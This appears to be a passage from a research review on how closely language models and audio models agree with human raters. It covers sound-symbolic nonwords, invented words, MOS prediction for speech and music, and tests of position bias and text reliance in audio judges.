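The two print tests used the same models, the same nine scales and the same kind of reader, yet agreement with the models was 85% in the first and 66% in the second. The tests differed mainly in how their items were chosen. For the first, the author chose the 54 combinations of pair and scale that looked strongest, six for each scale, from a possible 39,780 (4,420 pairs on nine scales). The second test included every contrast, and the nonwords representing each one were picked at random.

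Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of nonwords. People clearly prefer one nonword in 20 of the pairs, slightly prefer one in 30, and have no preference in the other 50. When people have a preference, the model always predicts it correctly, and it is usually most confident about the clear ones.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | People who choose the model's word | Number among the model's ten most confident |
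|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 20 | 90% | 8 |
| Slight preference | 30 | 70% | 2 |
| No preference | 50 | 50% | 0 |

People choose the model's word 64% of the time over all 100 pairs, and 86% of the time over the model's top ten. The 86% is the right figure for someone who wants ten nonwords that people will find spiky, and the 64% is the right one for someone who wants ratings of arbitrary nonwords. A paper that reports only the 86% badly overstates how well the model does for the second purpose.

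Even 65.7% probably overstates the agreement. The study used random words for that test, but it tested each contrast only on the one scale of nine where the models' effect was largest. Agreement on a randomly chosen scale would presumably be lower, but the study didn't measure this.

*Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) also found this gap. The study used an image generator to draw objects from prompts such as "a 3D rendering of a kiki shaped object", then asked people which nonword was in the prompt for each picture. People were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" and 55% of the time for nonwords in general.

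Selecting items by people's answers causes a different problem. Suppose twenty people judge each of 100 pairs on which nobody has any real preference. By luck, about six pairs will reach at least 70% agreement, and those six will average about 72%. With a new panel, their average would fall to about 50%.

This matters for the last row of the table of tests, because its items were less random than their label implies. For 20 of the 40 contrasts, the author reused pairs on which at least 75% of readers had agreed in print. In speech, average agreement on those 20 was at most about 74%, lower than in print. Chance in the print test may explain part of the drop, and the change from reading to hearing may explain the rest.

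The 68.4% also does not directly measure how well the models predict listeners' judgements. On the reused pairs, the predicted word was the one that readers had preferred, and on the other 20, the author wrote the question and the prediction without consulting any model. The test is good evidence that people hear these associations without seeing the letters. Of the two speech tests, only the one with selected items (76.7%) tested the models' own predictions on listeners, and nobody has done that with random items.

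### Where the predictions held and where they failed

In the large print test, readers chose the predicted word 76% of the time on shape, 72% on pleasantness, 65% to 68% on weight, texture and speed, and only 57% to 59% on brightness, size and elevation. Some pairs on the weaker scales had still done very well in the selected test, where 92.5% of readers chose "brob" over "brib" as the bigger word.

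Temperature was the weakest scale for both the models and the readers. It was the models' strongest scale for only two of the 220 contrasts. For those two, readers chose the predicted word 53.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing given the uncertainty. In the selected test, the models predicted that "meuyot" would feel warmer than "meulot", but only 39.8% of readers agreed. The author suggests that size and shape have counterparts in the mouth, such as how large the cavity is or how the tongue closes it, and that warmth has none.

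People agreed with the models more often where the models' effect was larger. For screening, this is the most useful result in the study, because the size of the effect can serve as a measure of confidence. The published correlation of 0.94 between the models' effect and the share of readers who chose a given word, calculated over the 54 selected pairs, makes this link look tighter than it is. The author had picked those pairs for large effects in either direction, so the points fall into two distant groups. The correlation over two such groups will be high whenever the models get the direction right, so it is weak evidence of how well they predict degrees of preference. In both print tests, people also answered faster on pairs where they agreed more, so the pairs near 50% were probably ones that people found hard to decide.

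The models predicted the effects of letters much better than the effects of whole words. Each contrast in the large print test had two carriers, which were pairs of nonwords with the same letters swapped. The difference in the models' ratings between the two carriers only weakly predicted the difference in people's choices, with a correlation of 0.27. Part of that weakness is noise in the human data, since 86 people judged each pair and the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about seven points. Still, these ratings would probably be little help in finding the spikiest of ten words that all contain an x.

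The choice of model mattered too. On the 440 random pairs, individual models picked the same word as most readers 72.3% to 78.9% of the time, and the three combined did so 80.8% of the time. These are shares of pairs, so they aren't comparable with the 65.7%, which is a share of individual choices. A single reader probably sided with the majority on about 70% of pairs, less often than the three models combined.

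Two models whose weights anyone can download did worse under the same procedure. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched the majority on 65.8% of pairs, and OLMo 2, with 13 billion, on 56.1%. The decline fits the link with model size that Loakman and colleagues found for sound symbolism in 2024. OLMo's problem was visible before any person took part, because its ratings were inconsistent. When the author split its nonword pairs into random halves, the effects from the two halves correlated at only 0.03. That check costs almost nothing, and anyone planning such a study could run it before paying participants.

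Listeners clearly went against the prediction on one spoken contrast. Only 35.8% of them thought that "focoes" felt more like wrapping around than "fojoes" did. That was one of the questions the author had written alone, so the wrong prediction was the author's and not the models'. Among the spoken pairs that the models did predict, the worst result was 49.5%, on a question about which word felt "more interlacing".

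### Why a model that reads spelling can predict a listener

There are two common explanations for how the three models' answers can agree with the listeners' answers, even though the models received no audio and the listeners saw no text.

One possible explanation is articulation. The letters k and t stand for abrupt sounds that stop the breath, while m and l stand for smooth ones, and people may link the abrupt sounds with sharp things. The study described each letter by 21 features of how a speaker produces its usual sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and correlated these features with the ratings. Across 118 combinations of feature and scale, the correlations for the models' choices closely matched those for people's choices (0.84). All 33 correlations that were statistically reliable for either the models or people had the same sign for both. The test is approximate because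 the features treat c, k, q and x as the same sound, so they can't explain why x seems spikier than k.

The other explanation is vocabulary. English has many words like "crush", "crack" and "crunch", so people and models might both have learned that "cr" goes with breaking things. If this were the only explanation, people who know little English should do worse. But the Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic speakers did better than chance, and listeners' accuracy didn't depend on how well they said they understood spoken English. The effects also remained after the author removed the rarest letters and controlled for how common each letter is, since a letter such as z may seem exotic only because it is rare.

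For people, then, the evidence favours an explanation based on the sounds themselves over one based on English vocabulary, but it isn't conclusive. Listeners rated their own proficiency, people who join an online research panel probably know at least some English, and other languages may have similar patterns in their own words.

A text-only model has no mouth, so it must have learned the associations from writing. Waal and Cassani, in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, found that language models represent how pleasant a nonword is even when it is new to them, both in isolation and within a sentence. So a model that has read enough real words can get this information from spelling. The two explanations may well both be right. If people tend to keep words whose sounds suit their meanings, vocabularies will reflect those preferences, and a model could learn them without access to the sounds. Asking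 the model to explain its ratings won't settle the question, since *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* warns that a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its ratings.

Spelling is probably a better guide to some qualities than to others. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* gave models invented words as text and as synthetic speech, and compared their answers with labels derived from earlier human ratings. The models distinguished big from small and fast from slow better with speech, but beautiful from ugly better with text. This may partly explain why the text-only predictions for size did so poorly with readers.

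### What the author concludes, and what is still imperfect

The author calls the models "a screening instrument and not a substitute for human judgment" and bases the paper's claims on the human tests. This fits the results. The models narrowed nearly 40,000 candidates to 54 on which people mostly agreed, and screening that many with human participants would have been unaffordable. But the models were also wrong about one random pair in five, and the only way to find out which ones was to ask people.

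Some features of the speech tests make the 76.7% harder to interpret:

- The models helped to choose the questions. Language models generated and screened several candidate wordings for each selected contrast, and the author, who reviewed every item, kept the one on which the three rating models agreed most. People still had to confirm the prediction, so the result isn't circular, but it describes favourable questions as well as favourable words. Some of the winners are odd ones to ask anybody, such as "Which feels more like destroying integrity?"
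- All the recordings came from one synthetic American English voice. Listeners didn't see the spelling, but a program that follows English habits had turned the spelling into sound. A Japanese or Arabic speaker reading the same nonword aloud would have said something else.
- The author checked the selected recordings only after the test and found that 7 of the 30 pairs fell short, either because the difference was inaudible or because more than the intended letters sounded different. Leaving those out changed no estimate.

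The participants were volunteers from one online platform, so the percentages describe them and not the speakers of five languages in general.

### Words that a model invented

A study can also have the model make the items and people test them. *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, the Czech and German study from the previous section, began by telling GPT-4 about a fictional South American tribe, the Tubar, whose words sound like what they mean. GPT-4 was then given 68 ordinary meanings one at a time, and for each it described a suitable sound and coined a word. "Movement", which it called flowing and continuous, became "looana". The researchers did this once with instructions in Czech and once in German, and respelled the words so that speakers of both languages could read them.

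Each participant then completed 34 trials. In each trial, they matched two words of their own language with two Tubar words, so guessing would again give 50%. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task.

| Tubar words | Czech speakers | German speakers | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made with Czech instructions | 66.7% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| Made with German instructions | 65.8% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 82.2% |

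In earlier work with the same meanings, Czech speakers matched 57.3% of Turkish words, 60.0% of Japanese words and 60.9% of Hindi words. They matched 80.3% in Latvian, which shares many related words with Czech. People therefore understood some of the meaning GPT-4 had put into the words. The researchers kept all 68 meanings instead of picking the most convincing words, so these figures belong with the unselected results above.

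The models poorly predicted which words people would find easy. Across individual words, success rates correlated at about 0.7 between the two models, about 0.5 between Czech and German speakers, and mostly around 0.34 between models and people. "Lómalu", for instance, was much easier for the models than for Czech speakers. Using GPT-4 to discard the weakest words would have removed some that people understood well.

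Some of the success came from word length rather than sound. In every group, people and models did better when the longer of the two familiar words went with the longer Tubar word, and for the models this was often the strongest cue. Matching length is a real clue to meaning, but not the kind GPT-4 had described when it coined the words. It could not have helped in the letter study, because the two nonwords in a pair always had the same length.

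## Agreement between audio models and listeners on speech and music

The models in the letter and word studies received only spelling. A researcher who has the recording can instead use a program that takes sound as input, either a mean opinion score (MOS) predictor or an audio model. MOS predictors agree well with listeners about recording quality, and audio models are getting closer to that level. Both agree with listeners much less about how a speaker delivers a sentence.

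### How a recording becomes a score

Engineers usually build a MOS predictor from a network that has already learned the patterns of speech from unrated recordings. They add a small layer that outputs a number, then train the network on thousands of rated clips until its output is close to the listeners' average rating. One open example is SSL-MOS, described in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022).

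An audio model doesn't need this training. The researcher sends it the clip with a written question, often including the instructions a panel would get, and reads the number in the reply. Some researchers train audio models on ratings as well. In *SpeechQualityLLM*, Monjur and Nirjon (2025) joined an audio network to the language model Llama 3.1 and trained them on NISQA, a collection of rated speech with noise, dropouts and other damage. A short script extracted the number from each written reply. These numbers correlated with listeners' average ratings at 0.86 when the model also received a clean copy of the recording, and at 0.78 when it didn't. The calculation left out clips whose replies contained no usable number, which would inflate the correlations if those clips were harder to rate.

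The replies could also include reasons, but these were sometimes meaningless. In one, the model wrote that the audio "suffers from simulated" and gave a score of 4.2, close to the listeners' 4.3. The training sentences had apparently used a file label in place of the cause.

A written digit is also a coarse score. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15 for one clip, and 0, 0.02, 0.18, 0.45 and 0.35 for another. Its most likely reply is 4 both times, so the clips tie. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives expected values of 3.63 and 4.13, which separate the clips and are closer to what a panel's average measures. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) uses this method. It takes the question, the scale and the audio as input and outputs a probability for each level without writing anything. Its developers trained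 it on human ratings, so in practice it is a MOS predictor that accepts questions in words.

### MOS prediction up to the VoiceMOS challenges

Telephone engineers had long used programs such as PESQ, which compares a transmitted recording with the clean original. Synthetic speech usually has no matching original, so researchers trained networks on listeners' ratings instead, including MOSNet in 2019 and NISQA and DNSMOS in 2021. These networks could do well on clips from the listening test they were trained on, but they typically failed on other tests. In 2022 Huang, Cooper and colleagues set up the VoiceMOS Challenge to compare methods on the same data. The data had 38 clips from each of 187 sources of speech, with eight ratings per clip, and 22 teams took part. The leading teams all adapted networks pretrained on unrated speech. When scores were averaged by source, the best rank correlation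 with listeners' ratings was 0.939, and the organisers' own baseline reached 0.921. On Chinese speech from a different listening test, with only 136 rated clips for training, the best result was 0.979. The team behind it had run its own listening test to get more ratings, but a baseline reached 0.975 without them.

Later rounds were harder. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* (2023), teams submitted predictions before anyone knew the listeners' scores, as in the preregistered studies of the previous section. The best entry in each track had a system-level correlation above 0.75, but Huang (2025) reports in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* that no single model did well on every track. In 2024 new listeners rated only the better synthesisers from the 2022 collection, and predictions matched these ratings much less well than they had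 matched the original ones. The 2025 round covered music and general audio, and the organisers returned to speech in 2026 because participants said its main problems remained unsolved.

### Predictors and audio models in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 VoiceMOS Challenge drew 18 teams. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the entries by how well their scores for single clips correlate with listeners' scores. Predicting listeners' scores for single clips is much harder than predicting how they rank whole systems.

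| What listeners judged | Best rank correlation over clips |
|---|---|
| Quality of speech after noise removal, 1 to 5 | 0.779 |
| Which of two cleaned-up versions is better, −3 to +3 | 0.487 |
| Naturalness of emotional synthetic speech | 0.758 |
| How well that speech matches the intended emotion | 0.785 |

The figure for comparisons is probably low because each pair held two cleaned-up versions of the same sentence. When clips are rated one at a time, a predictor scores better if it detects that one original recording was much noisier than another, and the pairs remove that easy difference. Predictors picked the right winner more often when listeners had a stronger preference, but researchers can't use this to decide which predictions to trust, because measuring the strength of a preference requires listeners.

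The organisers' baseline for emotion was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, an ordinary audio model, prompted with the listeners' instructions. Most teams beat it at predicting listeners' ratings of how well the speech matched the intended emotion, and every team that also predicted how positive, excited or dominant the speaker sounded beat it on those scales. The teams had 12,746 rated clips from the same listening test to train on, while Gemini had none, so the result mainly shows how much training on such ratings helps.

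*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted models with trained predictors at picking the better of two clips, and found this format more reliable than scoring clips one at a time. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio picked the faster speaker 46.9% of the time and correctly judged whether two pronunciations of a word matched 46.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Joining the two clips into one audio file, with four solved examples in the same format, raised these figures to 55.3% and 66.5%. Two people who had not worked on the datasets reached 77.8% and 69.5%.

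On sound quality, the same set-up compared with trained predictors as follows.

| Judge | English synthetic speech | Mandarin speech in noise | Thai synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio with four examples | 71.0% | 74.5% | 64.0% |
| UTMOS | 77.5% | 71.5% | 53.5% |
| MOSANET+ | 85.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| The two people | 71.0% | 78.0% | 77.5% |

MOSANET+, another MOS predictor, beat the two human listeners on English by 14 percentage points. The correct answer was the clip that the original panel had rated higher on average, and a single listener often disagrees with a panel. The English pairs, from SOMOS, were also easy, with average ratings more than a point apart. With about 200 pairs per dataset, a gap of one or two percentage points, such as the one between GPT-4o-Audio and MOSANET+ on Thai, is too small to be meaningful.

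Manakul and colleagues also report system rankings that correlate with human preferences at up to 0.93. That figure comes from chatbot replies that the researchers converted to speech. The human preferences were for the text, so the figure shows that the model followed the words. The better test of sound used 13 speech systems that had to follow spoken instructions about tone, accent or emotion as well as content. On this test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.91 by majority vote over three separate prompts, on content, sound quality and delivery. With 13 systems, the uncertainty range is roughly 0.73 to 0.97. Both models in the study are now old, so current ones may well do better.

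### Ranking systems and judging single clips

Averaging over many clips can make a weak predictor look excellent. *SOMOS* (2022) tested SSL-MOS on the paper's own English speech data, and *MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) introduced a predictor for computer-generated music. The table gives rank correlations.

| Predictor | Over clips | Over systems |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-MOS, trained and tested on SOMOS | 0.44 | 0.95 |
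| SSL-MOS, trained on the 2022 challenge's English data, tested on SOMOS | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| MuQ-Eval, trained and tested on generated music | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The SOMOS figures in the first row use a cleaned version of the ratings. With all ratings kept, the correlation over clips is 0.31, less than half the ceiling of about 0.68 that Cumlin's split halves imply. Noise in the listeners' ratings therefore explains only part of the gap between the correlations over clips and over systems.

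MuQ-Eval looks much stronger. Five experts rated each of its 2,748 clips, which came from 31 text-to-music programs. Zhu and colleagues kept a large pretrained music network fixed and trained only a small layer on top, in under two hours on one graphics card. More elaborate training made no real difference.

However, a correlation of 0.84 over clips doesn't show that a predictor can tell one generator's good clips from its bad ones. Suppose 70% of the variation in the clips' ratings comes from differences between generators, and 30% from differences among clips by the same generator. A program that recognised the generator and always gave its average rating would have a correlation of √0.7, or 0.84, over clips and 1 over systems, but it would be useless for picking the best of ten clips from one generator. MuQ-Eval may have partly learned to do this, because its training clips came from the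 same 31 generators as its test clips. For the same reason, the 0.96 doesn't show how well it would rank a new generator. Calculating the correlation separately within each generator's clips would show how well MuQ-Eval distinguishes good clips from bad ones by the same generator.

The same limit applies to speech. As in the first section's invented example, a predictor that ranks synthesisers well may not help to discard one synthesiser's bad takes. Those takes differ slightly, and mostly in delivery, which predictors judge least well.

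### Which qualities the programs predict well

*Qwen-Audio-Jev* provides the widest comparison within one model. Its large version is built on a language model with 35 billion parameters, and its Tiny version on one with 0.8 billion. The last column gives each error as the average distance from the human rating, as a share of the scale.

| Quality and dataset | Correlation, large | Correlation, Tiny | Error, Tiny |
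|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of synthetic speech (BVCC) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 9% |
| Dropouts and clicks (NISQA) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 10% |
| Overall quality (NISQA) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 11% |
| Distorted tone (NISQA) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 10% |
| Loudness (NISQA) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 14% |
| Noise (NISQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 15% |
| Intelligibility (TMHINT-QI) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 23% |
| Pronunciation accuracy (SpeechOcean762) | 0.41 | 0.33 | 16% |
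| Fluency (SpeechOcean762) | 0.39 | 0.43 | 10% |
| Rhythm and melody (SpeechOcean762) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 12% |

The 0.88 on BVCC is close to the ceiling of roughly 0.94 from the first section, which leaves little room for improvement on that dataset. The large version has no clear advantage on recording quality, but it did far better on tasks that depend on language, such as telling 20 languages apart, where it scored 99% and Tiny scored 40%.

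The model mostly failed to distinguish more fluent speakers from less fluent ones, with a correlation of 0.43, even though its 10% error on fluency was among the lowest for any quality. The human ratings probably lie close together, which can keep the error low even when the correlation is weak, as the first section described.

SpeechQualityLLM may help explain why recording quality is easier. Monjur and Nirjon tested two audio networks that feed the language model, and the one taken from Whisper, a speech recognition system, generally did worse on specific qualities. On dropouts it reached 0.48, while a network pretrained on all kinds of sound and then adjusted on NISQA reached 0.82. They suggest that a network trained to transcribe speech through noise learns to ignore the noise that listeners complain about. If so, an audio model that understands words very well may still judge sound quality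 poorly.

Predictors may judge delivery poorly partly because of their training data. *SOMOS* argues that listeners who hear older synthesisers base their naturalness ratings largely on how artificial the voice sounds. A predictor trained on those ratings would learn to detect buzz and distortion, which would be little help with a modern voice that sounds clean but stresses the wrong word. This explanation also fits the 2024 challenge, where predictions got worse once listeners rated only the good synthesisers.

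Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, tested this more directly with 860 clips of synthetic speech, many containing deliberate errors. Three linguists marked each clip on ten qualities, including the sounds of words, word stress, intonation, speaking rate and emotion. The four MOS predictors responded more to changes in pitch, timing and voice. The four audio models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, mostly detected errors within words, and only with some prompts. Neither the predictors nor the audio models covered all ten qualities.

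This result may overstate the predictors' ability. The researchers made most of the pitch, timing and voice errors by altering the finished audio, which can leave traces that a predictor might detect without detecting the wrong intonation itself. They made the word errors by having the synthesiser say the wrong sound cleanly. Human disagreement can't explain the predictors' trouble with word errors, because the linguists' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.82 on word stress and 0.77 on the sounds of words. Their agreement was only 0.47 on intonation and 0.46 on expressiveness, so the best score a predictor could reach on delivery is lower.

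Accent is also difficult for models to judge. In the 2026 challenge, most teams were better at predicting whether two clips had the same speaker than whether they had the same accent.

Music seems to follow the same pattern, although the evidence is weaker. Zhu and colleagues altered 114 highly rated clips and checked how often MuQ-Eval's score fell. It fell for 97% of clips after heavy compression and 99% after strong noise, but for only 43% to 58% after a change of pitch or speed, about what chance would give. They call this insensitivity to musical structure. But no listeners rated the altered clips, and a piece played slightly faster or higher may sound just as good. The test would be more convincing with errors that people notice, such as one instrument out of tune with the rest.

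MuQ-Eval also predicted how well the music matched the text prompt, with a correlation of 0.59 across clips. It never receives the prompt, so the correlation must come from something else, perhaps that better generators also follow instructions better.

### Moving to a new dataset or language

Agreement with listeners on one dataset is a poor guide to agreement on the next. In the SOMOS test, SSL-MOS trained on the 2022 challenge's data still ranked synthesisers fairly well (0.81), but its typical error on a synthesiser's average was about 1.3 points on a five-point scale. Using it to discard every synthesiser below 3 would have led to many mistakes. Training on SOMOS reduced the error to 0.2. Kusunoki and colleagues found that UTMOS's agreement with listeners fell even more between datasets.

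Language adds to the problem, though how much is unclear. On Thai, UTMOS was barely better than guessing, and no program came within ten percentage points of the two human listeners. GPT-4o-Audio lost less accuracy than the trained predictors, which Manakul and colleagues see as a reason to use audio models for languages with few ratings. That seems fair as a starting point, but 64% on a two-way choice is too low to replace listeners. The four solved examples didn't help with Thai either, since the plain prompt had scored 65.5%.

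Cooper and colleagues warn that researchers may find it hard to guess how different two datasets are. They ask authors who use a predictor to justify the choice.

A modest number of local ratings fixes much of this. The 2022 Chinese set needed only 136 rated clips. In MuQ-Eval, training on 150 clips gave a clip-level correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for about 1,540. With five ratings per clip, 150 clips require 750 ratings, which most projects could collect. Kusunoki and colleagues found that local ratings are less effective when they don't cover the systems under test.

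### Scoring speech from a written description

Text-only models can also judge speech from a description of the recording. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) evaluates programs that write captions about how a person speaks. Three language models judged the captions without receiving the audio. They compared each caption with data on the clip, such as the speaker's gender, accent, pitch and speed, the background noise and a tag like "awed". Each model scored the match from 1 to 10 three times, and the researchers averaged the nine scores.

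The researchers recruited 15 listeners to test the judges and kept the 13 who passed attention checks. Each listener heard 100 clips and chose the better of two captions for each, without seeing the data. The judges preferred one caption in 99 of the pairs, and the majority of listeners agreed with them on 85.9% of these. Agreement was higher when the two captions' scores were further apart.

| Gap between the judges' two scores | Pairs | Agreement with the majority |
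|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 15 | 73.3% |
| Small | 20 | 80.0% |
| Middle | 24 | 87.5% |
| Large | 25 | 92.0% |
| Largest | 15 | 93.3% |

Each row covers few pairs, and the 73.3% is 11 pairs out of 15, which could be chance. The steady rise is still useful because the gap comes from the judges, so it is known before anyone listens. A researcher could accept the judges' choice when the gap is wide and send pairs with narrow gaps to human listeners.

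The judges agreed with the majority of 13 listeners on 85.9% of pairs (uncertainty 78% to 92%), while two listeners picked the same caption on only 67.3%. Comparing these two figures makes the judges look better than they are, because one person's choice is noisier than a majority's, and any decent judge will agree with the majority more often than with a single listener. The 67.3% implies that a typical listener sided with the majority on at most about 81% of pairs, even counting that listener's own vote. The judges were therefore about as good as one listener and possibly a little better.

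The judges' ranking of the 14 caption sources correlated at 0.90 with a ranking from the listeners' votes alone, and both put the same five sources at the bottom. The rankings agreed less at the top. One source was a set of reference captions written by a language model from the same data the judges used. The judges gave these captions 9.9 out of 10 and the best general-purpose captioning program, MOSS-Audio, 6.3. The listeners, who had only the sound, put MOSS-Audio slightly ahead, but the difference wasn't clear. The judges probably scored the reference captions highly because they repeated the data, including details that listeners couldn't hear or didn't care about.

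The judges also depended on earlier human work, because annotators had tagged part of the collection. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that avoids this step by measuring the recording and giving a text-only model a structured description of the measurements. This works for pitch, speed and noise, which instruments can measure. A tag like "awed" is harder to replace, because it records how the voice sounded to a listener.

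## Experiments on what audio models respond to

An audio model's ratings can correlate with a panel's even if the model ignores the sound. Suppose programs generate music from written requests, and the requests for solo piano usually produce better music than the requests for choirs. A model that reads only the request could give every piano piece a 4 and every choir piece a 2, and its ratings would correlate with the listeners'. Similarly, if a test asks which of two clips is better, and the better clip comes second in 70% of pairs, a model that always answers "second" is right 70% of the time.

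Researchers can test such explanations by changing one thing at a time. If they remove the recording and the correlation stays the same, the model wasn't using the recording. If they swap the order of two clips and the model now prefers the other clip, its preference depended on the order.

### Removing or exchanging the recording

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, ran four tests of this kind on five open audio models. They used the 2,748 clips of generated music on which Zhu and colleagues had trained MuQ-Eval. Fourteen music experts had rated the clips for musical quality and how well they matched the written request. Each model received a clip, its written request and an instruction to rate the clip from 1 to 5. The researchers used the expected value over the five digits as the rating. When they used the most likely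 digit instead, Qwen2-Audio's correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.005 on a subset of the clips.

| Model | Correlation with audio | Correlation without audio | Weight on the clip received / the clip it replaced | Same position in both orders | Correlation across three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 95% | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 69% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
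| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 78% | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.11 | 99% | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.07 | 25% | 0.12 to 0.24 |

All the figures are for musical quality, and those in the last column come from 300 of the clips.

One expert's quality ratings correlated at 0.61 with the average of the other experts over all clips, but at only 0.25 among clips from the same generator. The experts therefore agreed much more about which generators were better than about which clips from one generator were better. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the five models, had a correlation of 0.31 over all clips and 0.30 within a generator. It was about as good as a single expert at comparing one generator's clips but much worse at comparing generators, with a correlation of 0.36 over the generators' averages, compared with 0.98 for one expert.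 MOS predictors usually show the opposite pattern to Qwen3-Omni, with good agreement on systems and poor agreement on clips.

In the first test, the researchers removed the recording and left the instruction unchanged. The correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.05. As a control, they predicted each clip's quality rating from the experts' ratings of other generators' clips for the same request, which gave a correlation of 0.08. So the models' agreement with the experts didn't come from the request, and the recording improved every model's correlation within a generator, by 0.05 to 0.23. But Qwen2.5-Omni's correlation with audio, 0.11, is barely higher than the control's.

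Models that answer questions about sound rely much more on text. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight open audio models three multiple-choice tests with and without the recordings. Without the recordings, the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy. One question, for example, asked for the source of a "moo" sound, which can be answered from the text alone. Most questions had four options, so some correct answers were lucky guesses. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, the models kept about 29% to 45%. That is still a lot for a test of hearing, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can rate sounds.

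Foo and colleagues left the audio out instead of playing silence, because earlier work had found that silence changes models' answers. The choice made little difference for the music ratings, where the correlations with 30 seconds of silence were between 0.00 and 0.04.

In the second music test, the researchers gave the model a different generator's clip for the same request and left the text unchanged. They did this 2,327 times, then used a regression to test whether the model's rating followed the experts' rating of the clip it received or of the clip that had been replaced. If a model used only the request, the regression would give both expert ratings about equal weight, since both clips came from that request. For quality, only the ratings from Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni clearly followed the clip they received, and Qwen2.5-Omni's showed no sign of doing so. For how well the music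 matched the request, all five models' ratings followed the clip they received.

When asked to rate quality, Qwen3-Omni mostly rated how well the music followed the request. Pairing the same clip with the wrong request lowered its quality rating by 1.05 points on average. Among clips from one generator, the model's quality ratings also followed the experts' ratings of the match (a coefficient of 0.37) much more closely than their ratings of quality (0.07). These coefficients separate the two influences only approximately, because the two kinds of expert rating correlate at 0.74.

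Leaving the request out of the instruction might fix this, though nobody has tested it directly. On SongEval, a second set of 2,399 generated songs that came without requests, Qwen3-Omni's correlation with the experts was 0.67. But the experts' ratings were more spread out there, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen2.5-Omni, the worst of the five on quality in the first set, was the best of the four smaller models on SongEval, with a correlation of 0.57.

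### Playing two clips in both orders

For the third test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski joined two 12-second clips for the same request, separated by a short tone, and asked which was better. They did this for 600 pairs, in both orders. A model that consistently rates one clip higher should switch its answer when the clips are swapped. A model that answers at random would pick the same position in both orders 50% of the time.

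Four of the five models picked the same position in 69% to 99% of pairs, and did so about as often when one clip was clearly better as when the two were close in quality. Music Flamingo picked the second clip nearly every time. Qwen3-Omni picked the same position in 25% of pairs, and less often when the clips differed more in quality. For a model like that, position seems to matter mainly when the clips are close. Manakul and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-Audio's position bias on synthetic speech grew as the gap in listeners' ratings narrowed.

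A model with position bias can still have a usable preference. The researchers also averaged each model's probabilities for the two answers over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. Music Flamingo's averaged preference agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs, almost the same as Qwen3-Omni's 67%, even though its written answers were useless. Averaging didn't help Qwen2-Audio (46%) or Audio Flamingo 3 (50%). Both did better when they rated the same clips one at a time, ordering 58% and 66% of the pairs as the experts did. Manakul and colleagues had found comparisons more reliable than single ratings for speech, so the better format seems to depend on the model and the task.

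Speech models, including closed ones, have the same problem. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested six audio models on several kinds of pairs, the easiest being a clean recording and a very noisy copy. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the clean one 98% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-Audio chose the same position in 97% of pairs, so it was right 51% of the time.

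A harder set had 60 pairs of speech clips whose average listener ratings differed by at least one point. Gemini judged each pair in both orders. It chose the same position both times in 42% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected from random choices, and it chose the clip listeners rated higher in 69% of all its answers. Choosing the same position both times gives one right answer out of two, so those pairs contribute 21 of the 69 percentage points. The other 48 points come from the 58% of pairs in which Gemini chose the same clip both times, so it was right on about 83% of those (29 of 35). A researcher could keep only these consistent answers and send the other pairs to listeners.

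The direction of the bias is hard to predict:

- In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which compares models on how speakers deliver their words, every model had a position bias. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip on all five criteria, whereas in the music test it favoured the second.
- SpeechJudge, a model trained on people's preferences about speech, favoured the second clip in the same benchmark. Its accuracy differed by 29 percentage points between the two positions.
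- In *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* (2026), a version of SpeechJudge gave the second clip nearly one extra point. A new model, trained on examples in which the better clip came first and second equally often, had almost no bias. The training differed in other ways too, so the balanced order may not be the whole reason.

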